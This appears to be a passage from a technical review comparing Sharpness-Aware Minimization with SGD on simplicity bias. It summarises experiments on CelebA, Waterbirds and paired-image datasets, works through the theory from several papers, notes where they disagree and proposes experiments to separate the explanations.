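Many images contain several clues to the same label. SGD tends to rely on the easiest of them, which is known as simplicity bias. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that SAM counteracts this bias and also learns the harder clues better than SGD does.

The researchers used four datasets, each with two labelled features that usually occur together. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to predict hair colour, which is correlated with gender in the training data. In Waterbirds, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. The other two datasets pair images, such as a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle, so that the class of one always determines the class of the other. After training, the researchers froze each network and trained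 a linear classifier on its last-layer representation to predict each feature separately, using data in which the two were no longer correlated.

| Dataset | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10.9% | 8.7% | 20.9% | 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | 11.7% | 7.8% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR and MNIST | 0.1% | 0.1% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 5.8% | 0.3% | 11.6% | 10.5% |

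The figures are error rates averaged over four runs. SAM reduced the error for the hard feature on all four datasets, although on Waterbirds and Fashion-MNIST the improvement was within about one standard deviation. It also reduced the error for the easy feature on three of them, sometimes by more than for the hard feature, so "balancing" doesn't quite describe the result. SAM's features were also more useful for kinds of image missing from the training data. On OfficeHome, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, models trained on the other three styles reached 74.5% accuracy on clip art with SAM and 71.6% with SGD.

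Springer and colleagues explain this with a small network that processes an easy and a hard feature separately, and a version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer. Suppose both last-layer weights are 1, and the network's responses to a correctly labelled example are 2 for the easy feature and 0.5 for the hard one. The perturbation moves each weight in proportion to the response, so with ρ = 0.5 it lowers the easy weight to 0.515 and the hard weight only to 0.879. The example's error factor rises from 0.076 to 0.187, so the network continues to learn from an example that the easy feature already fits. The larger drop in the easy weight also shifts the update towards the hard feature. Together, these changes make the step for the hard feature about 2.2 times as large as with SGD, and the step for the easy feature only 1.3 times as large.

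In the small network, each change alone improved the hard feature by a similar amount, and the two together matched SAM. In real networks, the researchers could confirm only that SAM gives examples more equal weight, because the features are not separate enough to measure the other change.

Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, found a related effect in diagonal networks that classify with logistic loss. Their example has the input (1, 2), so the second feature is the stronger one. With gradient descent, the weights for the two features grow at relative rates of 1 and 2. If both layers start with the same positive weights, SAM changes the rate for a feature of strength μ to

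μ(1 − ρμ/N),

where N is the length of the output's gradient and grows with the weights. At N = 2.5ρ, the rates are 0.6 for the weak feature and 0.4 for the strong one, so the weak feature grows faster. At N = 6ρ they are 0.83 and 1.33, and the strong feature takes over. If N starts below ρ, both weights shrink, another case where too large a radius prevents learning.

If the loss goes to zero, SAM ends up favouring the same direction as gradient descent. The two differ only in the path they take, with SAM placing more emphasis on weak features early on, so an analysis of the final solution would not show this difference. Moon and colleagues suggest that this early emphasis could help explain Kim and colleagues' results on atypical examples.

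Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, also argue that SAM reduces simplicity bias, this time in a simplified attention model. Their equations for the early growth of a weight v that learns a feature of strength s are

- gradient descent: growth rate proportional to s²v²
- SAM: growth rate proportional to s²v²(1 − 2ρ/(√3v)).

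SAM adds the same factor for strong and weak features at the same v, so it slows them equally. Learning times become more even only because weak features end with larger weights. For strengths of 2 and 1, starting weights of 0.1 and ρ = 0.043, the weak feature takes 4.12 times as long to learn as the strong one with gradient descent and 4.09 times as long with SAM. The theorem therefore supports only a very small effect in this example, although the paper's simulations with the full model showed visibly more even learning and a lower test loss.

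### Does SAM strengthen simplicity bias instead?

Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that whether an optimiser can stay near an exact fit depends on how far training examples share the same steep directions in the loss. These directions overlap when a network uses the same hidden units for many examples, which they call high coherence, but not when it memorises each example with its own unit. They prove that low coherence makes a solution less stable, and that SAM has a stricter stability condition than SGD.

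Their example uses Wen and colleagues' task, in which only the first two inputs matter. They construct exact fits that are all equally flat but use different numbers of inputs. Each additional input doubles the number of hidden units and roughly halves the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that measures coherence. SAM should therefore favour the fits that use the fewest inputs.

The measurements only partly support this. In a two-layer network, the average feature rank, measured here at 90% of the variance, fell from 6.2 with SGD to 5.6 with SAM at ρ = 0.1. But coherence also fell, from 134 to 66, although the theory predicts that SAM favours high coherence. Chang and Khanna point out that a flatter solution needs less coherence to be stable, which may be true but makes the prediction harder to test. Their conclusion that SAM is unlikely to end at a memorising solution also conflicts with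 Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which SAM generalised poorly on this task in a network with biases. The analysis is local, so it shows which solutions an optimiser can stay near but not which one it will reach.

The disagreement is partly about what "simple" means. The additional inputs in Chang and Khanna's construction are irrelevant, while Springer and colleagues' harder features predict the label. SAM could ignore irrelevant inputs and still learn several useful features. Springer and colleagues argue that SAM overcomes simplicity bias, yet Chang and Khanna cite them in support of their own view.

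### Which experiments would separate the explanations?

Low feature rank can't settle the question, because a few dimensions can represent several clues. A better test would be to train networks on data with an easy clue, a hard clue and some irrelevant inputs, then measure how well a linear classifier can recover each from the features. The hard clue should become easier to recover if SAM balances features, and harder if SAM strengthens simplicity bias in general. If only the irrelevant inputs become harder to recover, both groups could be right about the cases they studied.

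Testing SAM on rare patterns would help distinguish feature balancing from noise suppression. Researchers could add a few valid but unusual examples and some mislabelled ones to a dataset, then compute memorisation scores for SAM and SGD under identical settings. Zixiang Chen and colleagues' model suggests that both kinds of example would score lower with SAM than with SGD, because the model has no category for rare but useful patterns. If SAM instead emphasises weak features, the unusual examples should score higher with SAM. Kim and colleagues' results favour the second prediction, but their scores for the two methods came from separate studies.

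Splitting the gradient as Baek and colleagues did would allow another test. Springer and colleagues' results from a small network suggest that the error factor contributes about as much to learning hard features as the change in each feature's step size. If so, a version of SAM that perturbs only the error factor should improve the hard features in CelebA, even though it gained less than 2 points with wrong labels. If it doesn't, the small network is a poor guide to real ones, as the linear model was for label noise.
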